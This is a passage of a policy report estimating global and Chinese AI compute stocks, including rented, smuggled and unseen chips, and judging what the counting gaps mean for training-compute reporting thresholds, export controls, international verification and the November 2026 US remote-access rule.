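| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | 38,000 |
| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | part of $3 billion | 15,000 |
| Tencent | Oracle, outside China | 100,000 "advanced" chips | $7 billion | 100,000–253,000 |

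The Oracle contract is larger than all the others together, and its size in H100e depends on a detail that the reports leave out. It runs for five years, according to ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026), so the price per chip is:

$7 billion / (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) = $1.60 an hour

That was the going rate for an H200 in August 2025, when a Blackwell chip rented for at least $3.30 an hour. If the chips are H200s, the contract provides 100,000 H100e. If they are Blackwells, it provides 250,000 H100e, but then either Tencent paid half the market price or the $7 billion excludes part of the cost. The price of the Japanese contract looks more typical, since $1.2 billion would pay for 15,000 Blackwells for almost three years at $3.30 an hour.

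Nscale's contracts are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), so some of the chips they cover may not be running yet. Other arrangements have no published size. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CNBC* (2026) reported in March that ByteDance planned to use Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian company.

Some opponents of cloud controls argue that individual customers are too small to matter. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. The Oracle contract weakened this argument. Meta trained Llama 3, a leading model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, and Tencent is renting at least six times that much compute from one supplier.

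### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) used corporate filings, court records and trade data to identify two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Faisal (2026) summarised the findings in *CBS Investigation*.

The first, RiCloud AI, is a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen, but Nvidia records sales to RiCloud as US sales. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. This year it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company that used to import whisky. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 2,400 chips, or 6,000 H100e. A count by sales would assign these chips to the United States, a count by owner to RiCloud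 or its Chinese parent, and a count by user to the Taiwanese company or to unidentified customers.

The second, Aivres, builds servers. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. The US government put the parent on a trade blacklist in March 2023, but Aivres is not on the list. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records. Servers with Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that. Asia Times reported that those servers ultimately served Chinese customers.

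At $36,000 to $49,000 per Blackwell chip in a complete rack, the range behind Epoch AI's price estimate, $3 billion would buy 61,000 to 83,000 chips, or 155,000 to 210,000 H100e. These chips should not be added to the contracts in the table, because some could be counted twice. Aivres supplied the servers that INF Tech used in Indonesia, and it also supplied Megaspeed, whose missing chips are part of the smuggling estimate.

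AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing. Foreign ownership of an American company is legal, and Chinese owners do not necessarily use the chips themselves. In December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported on another Nvidia partner, which works with four blacklisted Chinese entities.

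### What cloud companies know about their customers

A cloud company knows which firm signed the contract, who pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It usually knows much less about what the customer uses them for. Tan reports that providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

The name on the contract may not identify the user either. Nscale's accounts show that Spring, a Singapore company, provided 73% of its revenue in 2025. Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, but Nscale did not mention ByteDance in the filing for its American share sale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Nscale presumably knew that ByteDance owned its biggest customer, but an analyst who relied on the filing would have credited the compute to Singapore.

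According to Tan, customers can also hide by using shell companies to conceal the real owner, using private networks to disguise their location, or splitting one large training job among several data centres. If a developer rents 2,000 chips from each of five providers, no single provider can tell that the customer has 10,000.

Intermediaries hide customers even when everyone acts legally, because each company deals only with the next one in the chain. INF Tech's chips passed from Nvidia to Aivres in California and then to a company in Jakarta, which rented them to Shanghai, as Tom's Hardware described from a Wall Street Journal investigation. The place that gets credit for the same 2,300 chips depends on the records an analyst uses:

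| Records | Where the chips appear |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales by customer headquarters | Probably the United States |
| Customs data and data-centre locations | Indonesia |
| A list of chip owners | The Jakarta company, under "Other" |
| The rental contract | A Chinese start-up |

Resale can also hide the hardware itself. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies trade and company records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months. Sellers without Nvidia credentials supplied the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts, where chips worth $1.7 million would be easy to miss.

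### How much compute Chinese firms use abroad

Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of the total. The contracts in the table total 165,000 to 320,000 H100e. If Chinese customers use all of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors located at Megaspeed, and these have the same mix of models as the missing ones, those chips would add about 190,000 H100e. The documented total by late 2026 would then be 360,000 to 510,000 H100e, including contracts that may not have started.

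Spending offers a way to allow for unreported contracts. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.3 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source told Reuters. Alibaba's planned overseas spending was higher, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carried the report. There is no figure for ByteDance. If all three spent $4.3 billion a year on rental alone, the total would be $13 billion:

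- At $1.45 per H100e-hour, a typical 2025 price: $13 billion / $12,700 a year = 1.0 million H100e
- At $4.50, the price Google is paying SpaceX: $13 billion / $39,400 a year = 330,000 H100e

This is a weak bound. The budgets are plans for 2027 that the companies began to cut after the November rule, so they don't measure capacity in 2026. Tencent's figure comes from one anonymous source and covers purchases as well as rental, while ByteDance's is an assumption. Alibaba may have planned to spend far more than Tencent, which would raise the range. The calculation also omits every smaller Chinese firm. However, one comparison suggests that reported contracts miss a good deal. The Oracle deal costs Tencent $1.4 billion a year, and even with the Japanese contract spread over three years, the known annual cost is only about two-fifths of its planned budget.

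Nvidia's revenue gives another rough limit, this time on purchases. The company recorded nearly $20 billion in sales to China last year, according to Faisal. Because Nvidia sorts revenue by customers' headquarters, this includes chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. Epoch AI's figures imply about 540,000 H20s sold in 2025, worth some $6.5 billion. If the remaining $13.5 billion had all been spent on B300s at $17,000 per H100e, it would have bought about 0.8 million H100e. The true number must be lower, because some of the money was spent on gaming cards, car chips and networking. But the limit applies only to companies that Nvidia classes as Chinese, so it would leave out RiCloud and any chips that Oracle or Nscale bought and rented to Chinese customers.

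These figures overlap and refer to different dates, so they shouldn't be added together. They are consistent with about 300,000 to 1 million H100e in late 2026, though the upper end is less certain. The Chinese-made, licensed and smuggled chips counted so far came to about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Compute abroad could therefore add between a sixth and a half to what Chinese firms appear to have, although the stock inside China has also grown since then.

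The ownership data can't narrow the range, because the quarter of Nvidia's compute whose owners are unidentified could contain several times as much. Evidence from the developers suggests the amount is not trivial. Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model after the United States tightened the rules. Moonshot AI warned that losing access to overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

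## Combining the corrections and checking the total

The table below starts from the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. That figure already includes the first two rows, which a count of Nvidia and AMD alone would omit.

| Gap | H100e at the end of 2025 (range) | Error | Effect on the 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Amazon's own chips | 4.7 million | Omitted chips | Already included |
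| Huawei and Cambricon chips | 0.75 million (0.6 to 0.9) | Omitted chips | Already included |
| Shortfall against Nvidia's own figures | 0.9 million (0 to 0.9) | Undercounted sales | Raises it |
| Smaller makers and other uncovered designs | 0.5 million (0.1 to 2.0) | Omitted chips | Raises it |
| Older chips and retirements | 0 (−0.3 to +0.4) | Omitted or worn-out chips | Either way |
| Gaming and workstation cards running AI | 0.2 million (0.1 to 0.5) | Omitted chips | Raises it |
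| Chips smuggled to China | 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6) | Misplaced chips | None |
| Chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent | 2.9 million | Unseen users | None |
| Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | 0.3 to 1.0 million, in late 2026 | Unseen users | None |
| Chips sold but not yet running | 4 million (2 to 8) | Timing | None, but lowers working capacity |

### The corrected world total

Four rows can still change the world total. Their central figures add 1.6 million H100e, for a total of 21.6 million. Adding all the low ends and then all the high ends would give a range of 19.9 to 23.8 million, but four separate estimates are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. A Monte Carlo estimate allows for this. A shortcut is to square each row's distance from its central figure to the end of its range, add the squares and take the root:

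- Upwards: √(0² + 1.5² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 1.6 million
- Downwards: √(0.9² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 1.0 million

That puts the total between 20.6 and 23.2 million H100e. Nearly all of the upward uncertainty comes from designs the count does not cover. The range leaves out other errors within the 20 million, such as a wrong split between TPU versions.

### China's share

Epoch AI's median estimate for the Nvidia chips that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. Huawei's chips add about 710,000 and Cambricon's about 35,000, bringing the total to about 1.15 million. The Chinese designers that Epoch AI doesn't track would add 0.1 million or more, so 1.2 million is a reasonable round figure.

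Moving smuggled chips to China's row leaves the denominator at 20 million.

| | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Official imports and domestic output | 1.2 million | 6% |
| With smuggling at the low end | 1.5 million | 7% |
| With smuggling at the median | 1.9 million | 9% |
| With smuggling at the high end | 2.8 million | 14% |
| Rented abroad, late 2026 (not added) | 0.3 to 1.0 million | |

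At the median, smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute in China. Rented chips are listed separately because they are in other countries and belong to other companies. Adding them to China's holdings would mean subtracting them from Norway's or Indonesia's, and the totals would then mix ownership with use.

The 7–14% range reflects only uncertainty about smuggling. If Huawei's 910C runs 8-bit work no faster than 16-bit work, China's median share falls from 9% to 8%.

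Customs records provide another estimate of China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. The estimate for China is close to the earlier 9%, although it also covers part of 2026. Yam News (2026) reported that China had 18% of the chips in the same data, a higher share because so many of its chips are slower models.

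Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, argue that far more chips reached China, including over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, and that upstream countries ship more GPUs than data centres outside China can account for. Most of their data is private, but their public evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers.

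The prices are harder to explain away, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000–450,000 each. A server with eight B200s would cost about $408,000 at Epoch AI's average price of $37,000 a chip, plus the 38% that one estimate adds for the rest of the server. But Nanos and colleagues show the average price jumping in 2026, after the date of the table. At the rates Epoch AI uses for OpenAI, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.0 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 1.8 million if every chip were a Blackwell. The first figure is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025, and the second is just above it.

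### Electricity

OpenAI's figure comes from converting megawatts into chips. CoreWeave offers the best test of that method because it has disclosed both. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip, about 1% more than the value Epoch AI uses for OpenAI's Hoppers.

CoreWeave's revenue provides a second check. Epoch AI estimated what the company's chips should have earned in 2025 if they were busy 80% of the time, with Hoppers renting for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3. The estimate was $4.93 billion, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

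These checks cover a small part of the world's stock. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which are based mainly on power or on the companies' data centres, account for only 18% of all the compute sold.

Even an exact figure for the electricity that AI chips use worldwide would not be enough to calculate their total computing power. Running 20 million H100e takes about 29 gigawatts if the chips are all Hoppers and 17 gigawatts if they are all Blackwells, so an analyst would also need to know the mix of chips, which usually comes from sales data. Power figures that include cooling would add more uncertainty, since a whole data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

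### Satellite images and the Horinger site

Most Chinese data-centre operators disclose less than CoreWeave, so researchers look at their buildings from above. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. AI servers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment is visible on the roof. The estimate took five steps:

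- The researchers bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. They set aside the north zone, whose buildings had too few cooling towers to hold powerful AI chips.
- From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
- They looked for signs of operation. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running by August 2026.
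- They reduced the capacity to about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. This left 170 megawatts for the three buildings.
- They filled the racks with the chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

The result is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes the site one of the largest AI sites in China, and about a fourteenth the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

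Only the first three steps depend on the images. The images don't show how full the racks are, and if they were full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. The images also can't identify the chips. A building with 170 megawatts of Blackwells would hold about 206,000 H100e, and from above it could look the same as one full of Ascends. Blackwells are unlikely at a Huawei campus, but at other Chinese sites the roof equipment doesn't reveal whether the chips are smuggled or domestic. The images also don't show whether the servers are busy or who is using them.

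The study is also a weak test of estimates of Huawei's sales, because Cottier and Bye took the chip mix from Epoch AI's sales estimates. They found the result plausible because the site would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. That share rules out a gross contradiction, but Huawei could still have easily supplied Horinger if its sales had been a third lower.

Horinger adds little evidence about the end of 2025, when only one building was running. Epoch AI estimates that building's capacity at 19,000 H100e, under 2% of China's official imports and domestic output.

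Researchers would have to find many more sites to test the whole Chinese total. Huawei had sold about 0.9 million H100e by March 2026, enough for 11 campuses like Horinger. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye named two others that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. If all three held only Ascends, they would account for roughly a quarter of Huawei's sales. Smaller sites may hold the rest, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for verified Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds.

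### Memory and packaging

Analysts can also set an upper limit on the number of unseen chips by counting the parts they would need, mainly HBM and TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took 80–85% of CoWoS capacity in late 2025 and nearly all HBM, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A separate Epoch AI estimate for all of 2025 put their share of both above 90%.

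The four companies sold about 12.7 million H100e in 2025. If other designers got as much compute from each unit of memory or packaging, the most they could have made is:

unseen H100e = 12.7 million × (1 − share) / share

| Share taken by the four companies | Most that others could have made in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 million H100e |
| 85% | 2.2 million |
| 90% | 1.4 million |
| 95% | 0.7 million |

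The number of chips that use both parts can't exceed the tighter limit, which is memory. At a share above 90%, fewer than 1.4 million H100e of unseen chips could exist from 2025, so the 2.0 million at the top of the table's range for uncovered designs looks too high. The true number is probably well below the limit, because the leftover supply also reflects unused capacity, partners' stocks and errors in the model.

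The memory limit also links two rows of the combined table. Epoch AI's model has 460,000 fewer Blackwells than Nvidia's figures imply. At 288 gigabytes each, the most that any Blackwell carries, and $15 a gigabyte, those chips would need $2.0 billion of HBM, or 6% of the $35 billion world market in 2025. If the missing Blackwells exist, less than 4% of the market was left for every other designer, enough for about 0.5 million H100e. The 0.9 million shortfall and the 2.0 million of uncovered designs are therefore unlikely to both be right, unless many of the unseen chips, like Cerebras's, use no HBM.

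The method has already detected one hidden stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM supply, or some $2.9 billion, could not be attributed to the four companies. Samsung's rush of shipments to China that December, worth about $1.4 billion, explains about half of that. Estimates for a single quarter are noisy, so the rest may be error.

Memory limits Chinese production too. If China bought as much foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls as SemiAnalysis believes, it would have had enough left, after making the Huawei chips that Epoch AI counts, for about 0.4 million H100e of additional chips by the end of 2025. Chinese designers outside the count probably made 0.1 to 0.25 million of that. Making many more uncounted chips would have required smuggled memory or designs without HBM.

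Counting parts also reveals chips that have been made but not yet sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, apparently in the hope of selling them to China. A sales count excludes these chips by definition, but they could add 0.7 million H100e to the stock within weeks of a sale.

### Which data would narrow the ranges

| Gap | Width of range | Most useful disclosure |
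|---|---|---|
| Chips sold but not running | 6 million H100e | Megawatts in service each quarter at every large cloud company |
| Nvidia chips with unidentified owners | Over 3 million | Nvidia's sales by final owner |
| Uncovered designs | 1.9 million | TSMC's packaging output by customer |
| Smuggling | 1.3 million | Location checks on a random sample of chips |
| Nvidia's sales by generation | 0.9 million | Nvidia's shipments of each model per quarter |
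| Chinese rental abroad | 0.7 million (late 2026) | Parent companies of large cloud customers |
| Huawei's 8-bit speed | 0.2 million | An official 8-bit rating for the 910C |

TSMC's customer list would help most with the total number of chips sold. It would show Microsoft's and Meta's chips, even though neither company sells them, and those of most start-ups. Nvidia's shipments by model would help second most, because the largest part of the count would no longer depend on a price estimate.

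For China's share, smuggling outweighs everything else. It moves the share by seven percentage points, against about one for Huawei's 8-bit speed. More indictments would help less than their size suggests, because prosecutors find the cases that are easiest to find and the detection rate stays unknown. A random sample avoids that problem. If inspectors located 1,000 servers, picked at random in proportion to their computing power, and found 5% of them in China, the share that Epoch AI's median implies, the 90% interval would be:

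5% ± 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 3.9% to 6.1%

The estimate of smuggled compute would then narrow from 0.29–1.6 million H100e to 0.5–0.8 million. Inspectors would have to trace each server themselves, given the dummy machines alleged in the Super Micro case. Methods that locate chips directly could make such a sample practical. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in these methods among US policymakers.

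Accounting for rented compute requires customer records, because a chip's location does not show who is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer scheme to learn how China uses compute. Under such a scheme, cloud companies would have to establish who their customers are. Their reports would have to arrive quickly to be useful, because the amount of compute sold each quarter is doubling every nine months.

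## Judging how far the gaps weaken compute governance

After the corrections, the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025 comes to between 20.6 and 23.2 million H100e. That range spans little more than a month's growth, so a government can use it to track how fast AI compute is growing, but it is far too rough to rule out a single forbidden training run.

### What 0.5% of the stock can do

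Half a percent of 20 million H100e is 100,000. If a developer trains on that many chips for 90 days and gets 30% of their rated 8-bit speed:

100,000 × 1,979 trillion × 0.3 × 7.78 million seconds = 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations

At 16 bits the same chips would perform half as many operations, 2.3 × 10²⁶. Running at 30% of peak performance is realistic for 16-bit work, since Meta's published figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 30.8 million H100-hours, work out to 35%.

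One contract can supply this much compute, as Tencent's lease from Oracle does.

### Reporting rules triggered by training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and applies from January 2027. The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence described earlier would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

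The table shows how many chips would reach each threshold in 90 days at 30% use.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | H100e needed at 16 bits | H100e needed at 8 bits | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 430 | 220 | 0.001–0.002% |
| European Union | 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 2,200 | 0.01–0.02% |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 22,000 | 0.1–0.2% |

The three laws can work with an inaccurate count because they require developers to report, and developers have records of their own training runs. A regulator needs an outside estimate only to look for developers who should have reported and didn't. The 2025 total is enough chips for about 460 simultaneous runs at California's threshold or 4,600 at the EU's, so the count does little to narrow the search. The count would be more useful if the threshold were higher. Performing 10²⁸ operations in 90 days takes 4.3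 million H100e at 16-bit precision, and no developer had that much at the end of 2025.

For compute governance, not knowing who uses the chips is a bigger problem than miscounting them. A regulator with a list of chip owners would ask Oracle about a model that Tencent trained on Oracle's chips. The unit of compute is also somewhat ambiguous. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their bit length, so a developer who trains at 8 bits can reach the threshold with half as many chips as one who trains at 16 bits.

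### Export controls and the compute gap

No plausible counting error would erase the American lead in AI compute. At the end of 2025, the United States held about 72% of the world's total, or roughly 14 million H100e. China held 1.9 million at the median estimate of smuggling, so the American total was between seven and eight times as large. Using the high estimates for both smuggling and chips rented abroad would give Chinese firms 3.8 million and lower the ratio to about four to one.

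The argument that smuggling defeats the controls depends on high estimates of the amount smuggled, such as the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues believe reached China. One test is to compare China's Nvidia compute with what it might have bought without the controls. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations had accounted for 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. The same share of the 13 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would be 2.6 to 3.3 million.

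| Smuggling estimate | Nvidia compute in China, legal and smuggled | Share of the shortfall that smuggling made good |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.29 million | 0.7 million H100e | 10–13% |
| Median, 0.66 million | 1.1 million | 23–30% |
| High, 1.6 million | 2.0 million | 56–73% |

On these figures, the controls lost between a tenth and three-quarters of their effect on Nvidia's chips. Rental would add to the loss, but the rental estimate dates from late 2026. The comparison also assumes that China's share of demand would have stayed the same without controls, which nobody can check.

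Besides smuggling and rental, Feith (2026) described a legal leak in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The Biden administration had folded its older limits on Chinese buyers into a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. Chinese companies still couldn't buy Blackwells at home, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could, until the Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. These purchases were neither smuggled nor rented, so neither estimate includes them.

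Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, nonetheless argues that the controls work. He cites Chinese AI companies' complaints about chip shortages and the effort that smugglers make as "signs of a policy that is biting." The smugglers' effort does show that the chips are scarce in China, but not how scarce. By this reasoning, more smuggling would count as success even if it met most of the demand.

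Feith's figures on production are better evidence. He cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that the United States would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. At 2.53 H100e per B300, Huawei's output would be 160,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch AI's later estimate is 880,000, more than twice the top of that range. Even so, Nvidia alone would make about 20 times as much as Huawei, so underestimating Huawei's output by this much doesn't overturn his conclusion.

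Nvidia's argument is about the longer term. Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they gave Chinese chip companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Market figures partly support his claim. IDC reported that Chinese vendors had 41% of their home market in 2025, and Nvidia's share fell to 34% in the first half of 2026. After the Commerce Department restricted rental in November, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shifted spending from Nvidia chips to domestic ones.

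Huawei's total output is nevertheless falling relative to that of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It made about 4% as much compute as those four companies together in 2025, and would make about 3% as much in 2026 if Nvidia's share of the four companies' sales stays near 60%. Extra orders can't change this quickly, because Huawei already sells everything it can make and is short of memory. Over several years, extra orders could pay for new memory and chip factories, but the present counts give little information about that.

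Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, and that Beijing's drive for self-reliance began before the chip rules. This is a good answer to the claim that controls alone created the rivals, but a comparison with other industries can't show that the controls had no effect. The H200 provides more direct evidence. The United States began licensing it in January 2026, and by April China had received none. Feith thinks Chinese government resistance may be one reason. If so, selling more chips would not necessarily keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

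Much of the dispute depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve, the counts suggest that the controls help, despite the leaks. If the aim is to stop any Chinese developer from training a model with 10²⁶ operations, they have already failed. By the low estimate, smuggled chips alone are enough for six such runs at once at 16-bit precision, provided that they sit in large connected clusters, which a sales count can't confirm.

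### Declared stocks under an international agreement

An agreement that requires countries to declare their chips needs the most accurate count, because inspectors would compare declarations with sales. The range for the corrected total spans 2.6 million H100e. An error that large could hide, or falsely suggest, enough chips to complete 60 runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 90 days.

Delays in installation would cause even more false alarms. Chips sold by the end of 2025 but not yet running totalled about 4 million H100e. To avoid these false alarms, owners would have to declare chips in warehouses, at server builders and in data centres, and inspectors would have to check all three.

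Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that relies less on subtraction. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
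- Authorities monitor the supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.

The first two parts reveal forbidden training on declared chips. Only the third can uncover an undeclared cluster, so Shavit's system still needs a chip count, but one that tracks individual chips from the factory.

With a complete factory record, inspectors could pick chips at random and ask to see them. Suppose that a country has hidden 43,000 H100e out of 20 million, or 0.22%, and that inspectors choose chips in proportion to their computing power. The chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one hidden chip is:

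1 − (1 − 0.0022)ⁿ

This reaches 95% with a sample of about 1,400 chips. At the EU's threshold, a country needs to hide only 4,300 H100e, so the sample has to be ten times as large.

Innocent losses make the job harder, because owners scrap broken chips and lose track of others. If 1% of chips are missing for these reasons, a sample of 1,400 will turn up about 14 missing chips even in a country that has hidden nothing. Inspectors would then need to tell a missing share of 1% from one of 1.22%. Keeping both false alarms and missed violations to 5% would take a sample of about 25,000 chips. Good records of scrapped chips would therefore save inspectors a lot of work.

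Shavit's design does not cover consumer devices. This matters little at California's threshold, because gaming cards are poorly suited to large training runs. It matters more at the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, since 1,300 RTX 4090s are fast enough on paper for a run of that size.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each method had an even chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But many of the technologies still need to be built or tested, and the proposal also needs safeguards against abuse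 of the monitoring.

Whistleblowers don't need a count of chips, so methods that rely on people may be more useful than better sales data for agreements with low thresholds.

### Forecasting what a developer can build

Forecasters can tolerate much larger errors because developers' compute grows quickly. OpenAI's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, so the top is 1.75 times the bottom. The power available to the company roughly tripled that year, and at that pace compute would grow by a factor of 1.75 in about six months. A forecaster who used either end of the interval would therefore date OpenAI's growth about three months earlier or later than one who used the middle estimate.

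Counting chips sold as chips running overstates a developer's working capacity. If its fleet triples every year and chips take three months to install, the estimate is 32% too high. Errors in the world total hardly matter, because a forecaster can start from the developer's own power figures.

The developer's choices are harder to predict. If OpenAI had used all of its 1.74 million H100e for one 90-day run, it could have performed 4 × 10²⁷ operations at 16 bits and 30% utilization. A company that also serves customers and runs experiments would not do that. If its largest run used half of the chips, it would perform five times as many operations as if it used a tenth of them, a difference far larger than the uncertainty in the count.

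Forecasts for Chinese developers are less reliable. Estimates of the compute they rent abroad range from 0.3 to 1.0 million H100e, and growing from the low figure to the high one would take about 13 months at OpenAI's growth rate. The estimate also combines all Chinese firms, most of which don't disclose their power.

### The remedies and the gaps they address

Most of the remedies under discussion in Washington would improve the data as well as restrict access to chips.

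| Remedy | Gap it would narrow | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks and inspections | Chips smuggled to China | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | Chips sold before the checks begin |
| Licences for remote access | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | In force for exported chips | Small sites and hidden customers |
| Reports by cloud companies | Unseen users in general | No general duty | Shell companies |
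| A chip registry | Omitted and misplaced chips | Optional in the Chip Security Act | Chips made in China |
| Stricter checks by chip factories | Dies that Chinese designers order abroad | In force | Designers who hide their owners |

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American export controls have traditionally applied only when a chip crosses a border, so they did not cover rented chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule to close this gap. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and attributed its text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

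The rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It defines "significant" as a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so:

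12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 H100s

About 300 Blackwells reach the same limit, which applies to the combined total for all such customers of a data centre and of any other data centres linked to it so that they work as one. Most of the rental contracts that journalists have uncovered are far larger. Even INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are nearly eight times the limit.

The limit is strict enough to prevent large training runs at a single site. With 758 H100s at 30% of their 16-bit speed, a developer would need about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. To perform 10²⁶ in 90 days, it would have to rent 758 at each of 57 separate sites and connect them, which could make them linked data centres under the rule. The rule restrains inference less than training, because a firm can serve a finished model to customers by running separate copies at unconnected sites, each below the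 limit.

How well the licence requirement works will depend on what exporters and cloud companies know about their customers, because it applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. It also covers later changes, so a data centre that starts renting to Chinese firms after it receives its chips can need a licence. But an exporter that relied on Nscale's share filing, for example, would not have learned that ByteDance was behind Nscale's biggest customer.

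Data centres that already served Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable. Chips in American data centres appear to fall outside this part of the rule, because selling a chip inside the United States is not an export.

The rule also:

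- requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers if the exporter reports the sale. These reports could help analysts place chips that Nvidia's accounts list only by the buyer's headquarters.
- gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

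The second provision addresses a source of computing power that may have been larger than smuggling. If Huawei could find enough memory and a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, the 2.9 million dies it obtained from TSMC would provide about 0.9 million H100e, compared with a median estimate of 0.66 million H100e for smuggled chips.

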